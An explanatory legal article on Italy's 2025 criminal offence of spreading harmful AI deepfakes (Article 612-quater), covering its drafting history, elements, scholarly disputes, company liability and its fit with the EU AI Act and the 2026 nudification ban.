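# Italy's criminal offence of spreading harmful AI deepfakes: Article 612-quater of the Penal Code

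## How the offence was created and what penalties it carries

Article 612-quater of Italy's Penal Code makes it a crime to cause a person unjust harm by handing over, publishing or otherwise spreading, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices falsified or altered with AI. The material must be capable of misleading people about whether it is genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Parliament added the article through Law 132 of 23 September 2025, Italy's national AI law, which appeared in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), the state's official journal, and took effect on 10 October 2025.

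Italians usually call Article 612-quater the deepfake offence, although its text does not contain the word. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that it seems authentic. In the most common kind, someone puts a real person's face on a body in a pornographic scene or uses AI to generate the whole scene. The criminal lawyer Lorenzo Picotti writes in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* that targets include neighbours, colleagues and classmates as well as celebrities. The same tools can copy a voice from a recording or make a politician appear to say something they never said.

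The article covers material that has been "falsified" or "altered", and the two words refer to different ways of making it. Picotti takes "altered" to mean that a genuine recording has been changed without authorisation, and "falsified" to include content that an AI system has generated from scratch. He argues that "falsified" would add nothing to "altered" if a genuine original always had to exist.

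The offence also does not cover a fake that its maker never shares, a crude montage that would fool no one, or a convincing forgery made by hand in ordinary editing software. *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) takes its definition of "AI system" from the AI Act, the EU's directly applicable rules on AI systems.

### The gap in the earlier law

Italy already had an offence for intimate images, Article 612-ter, which parliament added in 2019 and the press calls the revenge porn law. It punishes people who spread sexually explicit images or videos without the consent of those shown. Lawyers widely read it as not covering fabricated images of adults, because it was written for pictures that the offender had made or stolen and that were meant to stay private. A fabricated nude fits that description badly because the scene never took place, so there was no private picture to leak, and the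 body may belong to someone else. Italian courts may not extend a criminal offence by analogy, so it was risky for prosecutors to rely on the article's general purpose.

Children were already better protected than adults. Article 600-quater.1 covered "virtual" child abuse images, meaning images made from pictures of under-18s, or parts of such pictures, with graphic techniques good enough to make unreal situations look real. It could therefore apply when classmates circulated a fake nude of a 17-year-old girl, but no equivalent offence clearly applied if the victim was an 18-year-old woman.

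Before Article 612-quater, a deepfake victim had to rely on other laws. Defamation requires an attack on a person's reputation communicated to several people, so it does not cover a cloned voice used to trick one relative on the telephone. Impersonation law is aimed mainly at people who pass themselves off as someone else, which a man who posts a fake video of his neighbour is not doing. Privacy law could treat a face or a voice as personal data, but that is an indirect way to punish a forger. These laws helped some victims, but none dealt directly with harm caused by circulating a believable fake of a real person.

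### From the 2024 draft to the final vote

Giorgia Meloni's government approved its AI bill on 23 April 2024 and presented it to the Senate, where it became bill 1146. Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, sponsored it. The Senate passed it on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies amended it on 25 June and returned it the next day, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). Because both houses must approve an Italian bill in identical form, the Senate voted again and gave its final approval in September 2025, by 77 votes to 55.

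*Norme di principio in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, an undated government draft apparently from April 2024, contains an earlier and rather different version of Article 612-quater, with two levels of punishment. The draft was a working text, not the bill as tabled, so some of the changes may have happened before parliament saw the article.

| | Government draft, about April 2024 | Law 132/2025 |
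|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Sending, delivering, handing over, publishing or otherwise spreading a person's image, video or voice | Handing over, publishing or otherwise spreading images, videos or voices |
| Purpose | The offender must aim to harm the person | No purpose stated |
| Harm | Not required, but unjust harm raises the penalty | The offence is complete only if unjust harm follows |
| Prison term | Six months to three years, or one to five years if unjust harm follows | One to five years |

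The shorter list of verbs probably changes little. Federica Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, reads "otherwise spreading" as covering every way of passing the content to third parties, and she thinks giving it to just one can be enough.

The draft and the final law differ most in their treatment of harm, which only aggravated the offence under the draft but is now required for the offence to be complete. If a man sent a fake nude of his former partner to a group chat out of spite, and a moderator deleted it before anyone looked, he would have faced up to three years in prison under the draft. Under the final law, he would be guilty of an attempt at most. The meaning of unjust harm (*danno ingiusto*) is disputed, and a broad reading would narrow this difference.

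The final article is broader on intent than the draft, which covered only people who set out to injure someone. It still requires intent, and Picotti stresses that the intent must extend to the harm itself, but it requires no particular motive. Under the draft, someone who posted a fake video to attract paying subscribers, knowing it would harm the woman in it, could have argued in court that their only aim was money, but that argument does not help under the final article.

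The law also dropped the draft's reference to the victim's own image or voice, a smaller change that is easy to miss in translation. It refers instead to images, videos or voices in general, and ties only the harm and the missing consent to a particular person. This loosened the link between the person shown and the person harmed, and lawyers have argued about it.

Law 132/2025 omits other parts of the draft, which would have set a term of one to three years for impersonation with AI and made AI use an aggravating factor in fraud, computer fraud and money laundering. The draft would also have required broadcasters to mark AI-altered content that presented false facts as real, with an exemption for obvious satire and fiction. The law kept special penalty increases for a few crimes. Interfering with someone's political rights by AI-assisted deception now carries two to six years, and manipulating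 markets with AI carries two to seven. Someone who clones a grandson's voice to defraud a pensioner therefore faces the ordinary penalty for fraud, plus any increase a court can apply under the general aggravating circumstance described below.

In its explanatory report on the bill, the government argued that the state should weigh AI's opportunities against its risks, encouraging it where it improves people's lives and social cohesion and managing its dangers from a human-centred point of view. Ministers also thought new crimes might be necessary, so the 2024 draft asked parliament for power to create further offences where AI put specific interests at risk and amending existing offences would not protect them adequately. This reasoning is close to the argument that Article 612-ter left a gap, but in general terms. On politics, the draft said only that AI must not damage the democratic conduct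 of political life, while the final law adds a duty to protect democratic debate from unlawful interference, whoever causes it.

Picotti accepts much of this. He thinks the interest behind Article 612-quater deserves criminal protection, and he calls the law as a whole an important step. But he objects to its reliance on new crimes and heavier sentences in a field where criminal law should be the last resort. This objection seems weaker for Article 612-quater than for the law in general, since the older offences left adult victims without a clear remedy. It is stronger against the added penalties for conduct that was already criminal.

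### Prison terms and the victim's complaint

Article 612-quater carries one to five years in prison and no fine. Article 612-ter, which covers real sexual images and videos, carries one to six years and a fine of €5,000 to €15,000. Spreading a fake sexual video therefore has a lower maximum penalty than spreading a real one, even though viewers may be unable to tell them apart and the person shown may suffer just as much.

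The offence is also harder to prove than the one in Article 612-ter, which is complete once the material has been spread. Under Article 612-quater, the prosecution must show in addition that the content came from an AI system, that it could deceive, and that spreading it caused unjust harm. Picotti considers the harm requirement out of step with the neighbouring offences for this reason. An argument for the requirement is that Article 612-quater covers every kind of content, including jokes and political clips, and requiring harm keeps trivial cases out of the criminal courts.

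In most cases, the offence can be prosecuted only if the victim files a complaint (*querela*), a formal request for prosecution. Article 612-quater sets no deadline for filing, so the Penal Code's general limit of three months from the day the victim learns of the offence applies. Article 612-ter allows six months. Three months is not long for a victim to discover who posted a video, decide whether to relive the episode in court and find a lawyer, although the victim can file against an unknown person and leave the identification to the police.

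The person entitled to complain is the one who suffered the unjust harm. Picotti suggests that the victim is defined this way because the image or voice, being manipulated, may not show clearly whom it is supposed to represent.

Prosecutors can act without a complaint in three situations, and the wording here is the same in the 2024 draft and the final law:

- The deepfake is connected with another crime that the authorities must prosecute on their own initiative. Picotti mentions online extortion, aggravated stalking and crimes of criminal association. A gang that threatens to release fake nudes unless the victim pays, and then releases them, would be a typical case.
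- The victim is incapable because of age or infirmity. This spares a child or a person with a serious mental illness from depending on someone else's decision to complain.
- The target is a public authority, and the reason is the functions it performs. A fake recording of a mayor demanding a bribe would probably qualify. A fake holiday video of the same mayor, unrelated to the office, probably would not.

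The rule on public authorities fits awkwardly in Article 612-quater, which is placed among the crimes against the person, because a public authority may be an office or an agency. Picotti asks whether a prosecutor must identify a person who suffered the unjust harm, such as a candidate damaged by a fake clip during an election, or whether harm to the institution is enough. If it is enough, he points out, the offence extends beyond crimes against the person. The article does not settle the question.

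### Using AI as an aggravating circumstance

Law 132/2025 also added a general aggravating circumstance to Article 61 of the Penal Code, which lists factors that can increase the sentence for almost any crime. It applies when an offender used AI systems that were an insidious means, because of their nature or how the offender used them, or when using AI systems hindered public or private defence or made the consequences of the crime worse. It increases the sentence by up to one third.

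The law originally numbered this provision 11-decies, but a security decree of April 2025 had already used that number for something else. An official correction of 17 October 2025, a week after the law took effect, changed the number to 11-undecies. Commentaries from the first weeks often use the old number.

A court might not be able to add this increase to a sentence under Article 612-quater, because the circumstances in Article 61 count only when they are not already elements of the crime. Using AI is an element of Article 612-quater, so that fact alone cannot raise the sentence. Whether the further conditions can raise it is less clear. Picotti warns that they may duplicate elements of various offences or be absorbed by them. In fraud, for example, the "insidious means" overlaps with the trickery that the offence already requires. The same reasoning applies to deepfakes. Article 612-quater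 covers only content capable of deceiving, so it would be hard to count that deceptiveness again as insidiousness. Worse consequences similarly overlap with the unjust harm that the offence requires.

Hindering defence is therefore the most plausible candidate. If an offender used AI to keep changing a video so that platforms could not recognise and remove it, a prosecutor could argue that this went beyond the basic offence. If the court agreed, the maximum sentence would rise from five years to six years and eight months. In the ordinary case of one person posting one fake, the better view is that the circumstance does not increase the penalty.

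### Company liability since September 2026

For almost a year, only individuals could be held liable for this offence. Italian companies can face their own proceedings under Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 (Decree 231), but only for crimes on a closed list, which did not then include Article 612-quater. Accounts written in 2025 correctly describe that position, but it has since changed.

The government made the change under Law 132/2025, which had given it twelve months to issue decrees on the unlawful use of AI. The Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the draft decree, reached the Senate on 24 June 2026, and the cabinet gave its final approval on 4 August. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported that the final text, Legislative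 Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, was published in the official journal on 15 September. The decree took effect on 30 September and added Article 25-vicies to Decree 231. That article lists two crimes, Article 612-quater and a new offence covering missing safety measures in high-risk AI systems and tampering with such systems. A company cannot be liable for a deepfake that its staff spread before 30 September, though the staff themselves can be.

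The company is liable only if a senior figure or a subordinate committed the crime in its interest or to its advantage. An employee who uses the office computer to humiliate a former girlfriend does not make the employer liable. A marketing manager who releases an advertisement with an actor's cloned voice to save the actor's fee might well make the company liable, if the actor suffers unjust harm. Cristina Mingo, in Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*, gives lower production costs and an unfair competitive edge as examples of such an advantage. She adds that hiring an outside supplier does not automatically protect the client company.

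Under Decree 231, courts set fines in "quotas". The court chooses the number of quotas according to the seriousness of the case and the value of each, between about €258 and €1,549, according to the company's finances. Rinaldini reports that the draft decree provided for 200 to 700 quotas for Article 612-quater, which comes to roughly €51,600 to €1.08 million. The government revised the draft before approving it in August, but the change it announced, a separate rule for professional users of high-risk systems, concerned the other offence.

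The draft's sanctions also included suspension or withdrawal of licences, exclusion from public contracts and subsidies, and a ban on advertising goods or services. These could hurt some firms more than the fine, for example an advertising or media business that depends on public contracts. The drafters left out a complete ban on doing business because they considered it disproportionate.

Under Decree 231, a company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual who committed the crime, which matters when a video has passed through a creative team, an agency and a social media manager. But the decree also bars prosecutors from proceeding against the company if the offence depends on a complaint and the victim has not made one.

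A firm can defend itself by showing that it had adopted and actually applied an organisational model capable of preventing the crime. Rinaldini advises businesses to check whether they use generative AI to produce images, video or audio of real people and, if they do, to decide who may publish the material, who must approve it and what terms to include in contracts with outside agencies. She does not think that every company needs a special protocol. However, Article 612-quater is not confined to high-risk systems, so it could concern many more businesses than the safety offence beside it, including firms whose only AI tool is an image generator in the marketing department.

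## What the offence protects and where lawyers disagree about its reach

Italian lawyers usually begin analysing an offence by identifying the right or good it protects (its *bene giuridico*). Courts use this to interpret unclear wording and to help decide who the victim is. Article 612-quater leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what it protects, because it only loosely links the person shown to the person harmed.

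### The protected interest

Spreading a pornographic deepfake damages the reputation of the person shown. Beatrice Fragasso, in the journal *Sistema penale* (2025), argues that it also attacks that person's intimacy, privacy and sexual self-determination, no less than spreading a real image does. Parliament placed the article directly after Article 612-ter, among the crimes against moral freedom, which supports her view. So does the government's explanatory report, which described the wrong as an injury to self-determination and the full development of the personality. Giulio Vaccari, in *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell'intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025* (2025), relies on the same placement and identifies dignity and self-determination as the interests the offence protects. On either account, the victim is normally the person whose face or voice the offender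 used.

Picotti thinks this describes Article 612-ter better than Article 612-quater. He thinks Article 612-quater protects a new right not to be deceived or adversely influenced by AI, which belongs to anyone who receives the content. His best argument is that the offence covers any subject matter, extends to voices and requires material that could mislead people about whether it is genuine, while Article 612-ter has none of these features. If parliament had cared only about sexual privacy, it would have had little reason to require that the material could mislead, since a fake can humiliate someone without fooling anybody. He also points to the AI Act, which bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm.

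The disagreement matters most when the person imitated and the person deceived are different people. Suppose a swindler clones a young man's voice and uses it to persuade his grandmother to transfer €5,000. On Picotti's account, the grandmother is a victim of the deepfake offence because she heard the false voice and lost money through it. On Fragasso's account, the grandson is the more natural victim, although the money was not his. The sponsors of a separate bill, published by the Senato della Repubblica, wanted to expressly protect both people whose image is manipulated without their consent and people swindled with the help of deepfakes.

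Whose consent matters also changes. An actor might license his cloned voice for an advertisement that promotes a worthless investment with invented praise. The investors have not agreed to the fake, but if only the actor's consent counts, the promoter has not committed this offence, though he may be guilty of others.

Picotti's account also has problems. It makes a recipient's consent largely irrelevant, because people who knowingly agree to receive a fake are not deceived by it, and people who do not know it is fake cannot really agree. It also fits the most common case badly, since the woman in a fake nude knows that it is fake and suffers because other people may believe it.

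The wording allows a compromise between the theories. It requires harm to "a person" and the absence of that person's consent, so the relevant consent is most naturally that of whoever suffers the harm. The grandmother and the grandson could then both be victims, if each suffered unjust harm. But this reading makes the offence very wide, with the harm requirement as its main limit.

### AI systems and invented content

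Law 132/2025 adopts the AI Act's definition of an AI system as an automated system that operates with some autonomy and may adapt after release. The system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Camilla Burelli, in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, explains that the law's definitions are meant to ensure uniform terms and legal certainty.

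Fragasso is less sure that the AI Act's definition of an AI system provides certainty. It probably includes programs that have existed for years and that few people would call intelligent, so the new crimes may cover tools no more dangerous than older technology. She still accepts the definition, because European bodies will apply and interpret it for years and should give judges stable criteria. Picotti defends it on its merits. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention defines a computer system as a device that processes data by running a program, whereas the AI Act defines an AI system by what it can do. He thinks a criminal court can establish those capabilities whatever the underlying technique.

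Fragasso expects the parties to argue over this element at trial, especially if the tool came from an illegal source and never went through the AI Act's procedures. Ordinary editing software raises a similar problem. Forging a nude by hand in such a program falls outside the offence, but using the program's AI tool to generate the missing skin may fall within it. The victim suffers equally in both cases. The best justification for treating them differently is that AI lets people with no skill produce convincing fakes cheaply and in large numbers.

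Picotti reads "falsified" to include content generated from nothing, which could take the offence further still. For example, a romance fraudster may use the face of a woman who does not exist, and the man who is deceived may lose his savings. The picture is false as a representation of reality, but nobody's image has been misused. The man could be a victim of the offence if it protects recipients, but if it protects only people whose likeness someone has faked, there is no victim. The article's heading refers to content "generated or altered", which supports Picotti on the meaning of the word but does not settle whose interests the offence protects.

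### Spreading and consent

Rinaldini thinks one recipient can be enough but also says that the content must actually circulate. These statements are compatible if delivery to one outsider counts as circulation, as the verb "handing over" suggests. A man who sends a fake nude only to the woman it depicts has not given it to a third party. He may be guilty of threats or extortion, but Article 612-quater fits poorly unless a recipient can also be the victim. The scam call to the grandmother raises the same issue, and also the question of whether playing a synthetic voice over the telephone counts as "handing over" or "spreading" it.

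The offence does not cover making a fake and keeping it. Gian Marco Caletti, in a 2024 book on the criminal law of body images, distinguishes creation from spreading by how much harm each does. The argument for punishing creation is that someone who finds a folder of fake nudes of herself on a colleague's laptop has good reason to be afraid. The argument against is that nobody else may ever see them, and the state would be punishing something close to a private fantasy. A later bill would go further than the present law. Its title, as given in the Senato della Repubblica's *Fascicolo Iter DDL S. 1678* (2026), refers to making *or* spreading altered content without consent. In mid-March 2026 it was still waiting for the Senate to assign it to a committee.

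Picotti treats the absence of consent as an element of the offence, so someone who honestly believes that the person agreed lacks the necessary intent. The consent must also cover the spreading. If a student lets a friend make a fake video of her as a joke, that does not mean she has agreed to have it shared in the class group chat.

### Capacity to deceive, labels and satire

For Vaccari, the AI system must be capable of deceiving, while Picotti applies that requirement to the resulting image, video or voice. Picotti's reading is better, because the article refers to deception about the content's genuineness. A generator's power also does not determine whether a particular output is convincing, since even a powerful one can produce a hand with seven fingers. Picotti's test is objective and based on the ordinary discernment of the people who receive the communication, so the prosecution does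 not need to find someone who was actually fooled.

The article contains no exemption for satire, so a satirist's main protection is that the work could not deceive. This will usually protect an absurd scene, and it should protect a realistic one with a clear label if the court considers the label together with the clip. If the court looked at the file alone, it might find a realistic parody deceptive despite the words "made with AI" across the screen. Picotti's emphasis on recipients suggests that the label should count, since recipients see both the clip and the label. A label gives weaker protection if it is in small print or appears only after the user opens the caption.

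Under this test, Article 612-quater appears not to cover a crude "undressing" image that fools nobody or a realistic one labelled "AI", although other offences may. Either image could still humiliate its target in front of a whole school. A montage that il Giornale's *La forzista Matilde Siracusano “spogliata” dall’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported in September is harder to classify. It showed politicians about to eat a cake marked "Calabria", with the MP Matilde Siracusano's top removed from under her jacket. Few viewers would take the cake scene for a real dinner, but some might think the photograph of her was real. Article 612-quater does not make clear whether one believable detail in an obviously satirical scene is enough to meet the test.

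### Unjust harm and the intent to cause it

This offence is harder to prove than the one in Article 612-ter, partly because the prosecution must prove unjust harm and show that the offender's intent extended to it. Italian criminal law generally treats a result as intended even if the offender only foresaw it as a real possibility and accepted it. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke therefore cannot avoid liability simply by saying that he did not want her to suffer, but the prosecution must still show that he realised she might.

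The harm element adds to the burden of proof. It is also vague, and Fragasso thinks it too vague for a criminal offence. She would have preferred parliament to name the interests at stake, so that people could tell in advance what the law forbids. She quotes the scholar Gaia Fiorinelli, who warned that the wording could allow unlimited, almost civil-law punishment of any damage done with generative AI.

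Picotti shares the concern about proof and suggests two ways to reduce it. A court could treat harm as inherent in the act, because online content can reach anyone in the world immediately. Otherwise, it should read "harm" very broadly and not limit it to financial loss. Fragasso agrees that the harm need not be financial. On this reading, shame, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's own image could all count.

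The broad reading is convincing, but presuming harm from every act of spreading goes too far. It would undo the change from the 2024 draft and make the offence wider than its text. The broad reading also has a drawback, because each new kind of harm it accepts makes conviction easier and strengthens Fragasso's complaint about vagueness.

The word "unjust" should exclude some cases. Picotti argues that the harm must itself break a legal rule, separately from the wrong of faking and spreading the content. Lawyers call this "double injustice", an idea Italian courts developed for the now repealed offence of abuse of office. Suppose a fake clip prompts a company to examine a manager's accounts, and it discovers that he really has been stealing. Losing his job harms him, but it is hard to call that harm unjust. It is much easier to call the harm unjust when an employer dismisses a woman because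 he believes a fake sex video of her.

Picotti also expects difficulty in proving causation, because an AI system acts with some autonomy and sometimes unpredictably. That seems a minor problem for most deepfakes, since a person looked at the result and chose to send it. It will often be harder to distinguish the effect of the fake from other causes, for instance when a candidate was already losing or a couple was already separating. NT+ Diritto reports that in civil claims, Legislative Decree 160/2026 presumes the causal link between a violation and the damage. In criminal cases, prosecutors must prove the link beyond reasonable doubt.

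Requiring harm to a person may be the wrong test for political deepfakes. Fragasso mentions the fake video in which Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It could have damaged his reputation, but the greater danger was to the country's defence. She cites Federico Consulich's view that an offence based on harm to a person is inadequate in such cases.

### Criminal law as a last resort

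Picotti calls the law's general approach "pan-penal". He says that many of its heavier penalties serve mainly as political messages, and that parliament should have begun with detailed precautionary rules and safety standards. His examples are self-driving cars, medicine, stock trading and home automation. In those fields, a good standard can prevent an accident that a prison sentence would only punish afterwards. Standards are much less help against a man who wants to humiliate his former partner, because although rules for commercial image generators may stop some fakes, he can use a model without safeguards on his own computer.

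Fragasso accepts the case for a specific offence against sexual deepfakes but doubts that Article 612-quater was the best one. She suggests that a crime limited to spreading manipulated sexual images, without a separate harm requirement, might have been simpler. The Camera dei deputati's *Introduzione dell'articolo 612-quater del codice penale* describes a similar 2021 bill, which covered only images manipulated to make real people appear nude. Fragasso's argument is a stronger form of the last-resort objection than a general complaint about new crimes, because she accepts that there was a gap in the law and asks why parliament needed such a wide offence to fill it. In parliament's defence, a cloned voice or a fake video of a teacher shouting racist abuse can also ruin someone's life, and a narrow sexual offence would leave those victims to the older laws.

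Parliament could still have specified the harms covered by Article 612-quater more precisely. The article has no list comparable to the one in the 2026 offence on AI safety measures. Rinaldini praises the drafters of that offence for confining it to high-risk systems and to concrete danger to life, personal or public safety, or state security.

Punishment is also slow. The opinion piece *Deepfake al voto*, published by Creatori di Futuro, argues that criminal trials cannot keep pace with an election campaign and proposes rapid administrative removal, with protection for satire and declared parody. Law 132/2025 directed the government to create tools for blocking and removing unlawful content. A removal order can limit the damage within hours, but it does little to deter someone willing to repost the video.

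### Three invented cases

Suppose Marco runs a photograph of his colleague Giulia through an "undressing" app and sends the realistic result to one friend. Most elements of the offence are present, because he used AI to alter a genuine picture and shared it without her consent, and the image could deceive an ordinary viewer. If the friend shows it around the office and Giulia hears about it, the harm is clear and a conviction is likely, provided Marco at least foresaw and accepted that outcome. If the friend deletes it and tells nobody, the result depends on how the court interprets the harm requirement. It could convict if it treats harm as inherent, but if it requires an actual consequence, it might find the offence incomplete, even though sending a real intimate picture would have completed the offence in Article 612-ter.

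In the second case, a campaign volunteer clones the voice of Anna, a candidate for mayor, and posts a recording in which she promises to close the local hospital. The clip sounds real, and Anna has not consented. She can point to damage to her reputation without proving how many votes she lost, so the offence probably applies if the volunteer meant to discredit her. It is less certain whether the offence covers the voters. Under Picotti's theory they have an interest of their own, but each would still need to have suffered unjust harm, and being briefly misled may not be enough. If the clip deceived people into voting against their real wishes, prosecutors could consider the separate crime against political rights, which Picotti sees as protecting elections more directly.

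The third case is a video in which a minister sings an aria about his own tax policy, with the label "AI parody" visible throughout. It could not deceive an ordinary viewer, so the offence does not apply, even if the video makes the minister look foolish. If another user crops out the label, adds a more plausible soundtrack and posts the clip as a leaked recording, that user may commit the offence. The original author should not be responsible for the second version merely because someone else could make it.

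### Overlap with defamation, impersonation and fraud

Unlike the 2021 bill, Article 612-quater lacks the common Italian clause under which an offence gives way to a more serious crime, so courts must apply the Penal Code's general rules. When two provisions cover the same matter, only the more specific one applies. When each requires something the other does not, a single act can breach both, and the judge starts from the sentence for the more serious offence and increases it.

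On that test, a defendant can usually be convicted of both defamation and the deepfake offence, because defamation requires an audience of several people but not AI, deceptive content or actual harm. Anna's case could involve both. If the only unjust harm were the damage to her reputation, the defence would have a fair argument against punishing it twice, but Italian courts generally compare the legal definitions of the offences rather than the facts of the case.

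Impersonation requires the offender to mislead someone, for example by taking another person's place, in order to gain an advantage or cause harm. Someone who runs a false account in a neighbour's name and fills it with deepfakes might meet that description. Only another crime against public trust can displace the impersonation article, and Article 612-quater is not one, so both articles could apply.

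The disagreement over who counts as the victim also matters in fraud cases. A swindler who calls a grandmother using a clone of her grandson's voice commits fraud against her because he deceives her and profits from her loss. Basic fraud carries six months to three years in prison. If she is also a victim under Article 612-quater, and the call counts as spreading a voice, he also faces that article's higher range of one to five years. If the article protects only the person imitated, prosecutors would have to show that the grandson himself suffered unjust harm.

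## How the offence fits with the EU AI Act and the directive on violence against women

Under Article 612-quater, a criminal court can imprison a person who harmed someone by spreading a deepfake, whether or not that person made it. The AI Act deals mainly with the businesses behind AI software. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use those systems under their own authority. Regulators enforce these duties with administrative fines.

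The AI Act and Article 612-quater can both apply to the same episode. If a paid website "undresses" photographs and a customer posts the result, a regulator can fine the website's operator while a prosecutor charges the customer. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also covers foreign providers that place systems on the EU market or whose systems' output is used there. However, a fine may be hard to collect from an anonymous operator outside Europe.

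A person who uses an AI tool to make a deepfake may have no obligations under the AI Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home probably falls within that exception. Posting the image publicly probably does not change this, because the exception concerns how he uses the AI system, and he has finished using it by the time he posts. One could argue otherwise by analogy with EU data protection law, which has a similar exception for household activity that the Court of Justice does not apply to posts on the open internet. Article 612-quater has no exception for private individuals, so it matters most for people who are exempt from the AI Act.

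### The AI Act's definition of a deep fake

Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a "deep fake" as image, audio or video content generated or manipulated by AI that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. Fragasso uses this definition in *Sistema penale* to explain the main target of Article 612-quater. The Italian parliament adopted the Act's definitions of AI systems and AI models, but not this one. Judges can still consult it because Article 1(2) of Law 132/2025 requires courts to interpret that law in line with the AI Act.

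The EU definition covers more subjects than the Italian article. A realistic fake video of the Colosseum on fire is a deep fake under the AI Act because it resembles an existing place. Article 612-quater applies only if spreading the video causes unjust harm to a person, such as the owner of a nearby restaurant, and the person who posted it at least accepted that risk. The Act also covers every kind of audio, including a fake explosion, whereas the Italian article mentions only images, videos and voices.

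The EU definition is narrower in another respect, because the content must resemble something that exists. A picture of the invented woman in a romance fraud probably does not meet that condition, but Picotti's reading of "falsified" would bring it within the Italian offence. A court that used Article 3(60) to narrow Article 612-quater would therefore reject part of his interpretation.

### Marking and disclosure under Article 50

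Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its origin. Deployers who use AI to produce a deep fake must clearly tell the audience that the content is artificial, no later than when a person first encounters it.

Providers do not have to mark output from tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. The Act also exempts some uses that the law authorises for investigating crime. If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the deployer must still disclose that it contains AI-made content, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. For a television sketch, a notice in the opening credits might be enough. A private individual who makes a parody for fun does not have to disclose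 anything, under the personal-use exception.

The transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes that date as a late compromise between the February 2027 deadline sought by the Commission and the Council and the November 2026 deadline sought by the European Parliament. Deployers got no extension, so a company that published a deep fake in September 2026 using an older generator had to disclose that the content was artificial, even if the generator's provider did not yet have to mark it.

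Federica Paolucci's contribution to *Osservatorio 2 2026* (2026) is about the final code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, dated 10 June 2026. A company that follows such a code is not legally presumed to comply with the Act. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small, medium-sized and small mid-cap companies.

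A disclosure can defeat a charge under Article 612-quater if it stops the content from deceiving ordinary viewers. The machine-readable mark cannot do this, because viewers do not see it. The mark may help the prosecution prove that the content came from an AI system, though tools sold illegally are unlikely to add one. Credits that satisfy Article 50 for a satirical programme may not be a defence for a short clip taken from the programme, if someone who sees only the clip could think it is real.

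Compliance with Article 50 of the AI Act is not a general defence, since under recital 137 meeting the transparency duties does not show that the content is lawful. A breach does not prove the Italian offence either. For example, a museum that posts an unlabelled AI video of its own courtyard under snow may owe a fine without having harmed anyone. In a criminal trial, a missing label would support the argument that the content could deceive, and deliberate removal of a label would be relevant to intent. The prosecutor would still have to prove harm and the absence of consent. Under Picotti's "double injustice" test, a missing label would not make the harm unjust.

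### Manipulative AI and Picotti's theory

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the EU prohibits outright. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned supplying or using AI systems that employ subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under three conditions:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
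- It leads them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines for breaking an Article 5 prohibition of the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Picotti thinks Article 612-quater rests on a right not to be deceived by AI, and he bases that right on this ban.

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act fits the case of a grandmother who transfers money after hearing her grandson's cloned voice, because the deception leads her to make a costly decision. It does not fit a fake nude that circulates in an office, because the colleagues who look at it need not decide anything. Picotti himself points out that the EU ban can also apply when there is only a danger of significant harm, while the Italian offence requires the harm to happen. These differences make the offence an odd way to back Article 5(1)(a)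 with criminal penalties, if that was parliament's aim.

The ban's wording also gives some support to the compromise between his theory and Fragasso's, because it covers harm to the person deceived, to "another person" or to a group. Under EU law, then, one person may believe the fake and another may be harmed by it, as when an employer dismisses a woman over a false sex video. Article 5 is good evidence that freedom from manipulation deserves legal protection, but weaker evidence that Italy's parliament meant this offence mainly to protect that freedom.

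### The 2026 ban on AI tools for sexual images

The AI Act originally contained no express ban on "nudification" apps. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added one that applies from 2 December 2026. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council and the European Parliament each introduced a version in March 2026, as Cuatrecasas recounts. The extra time for marking older systems' output also ended on 2 December, according to Tremolada (2026) in *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?*

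The new Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to the making of the material. Its companion, Article 5(1)(bb), covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to produce such material, as the maker of a nudification app does. The provider of a general-purpose tool also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. Such measures include filtering prompts, training the model to refuse and cleaning the training data. An image generator does not become illegal just because one determined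 user broke through good safeguards.

Releasing a system free of charge under an open-source licence does not avoid the prohibition, though under the EU recitals regulators may consider that form of release when judging which corrective measures are reasonable. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material, so generating a nude image by accident is not a breach.

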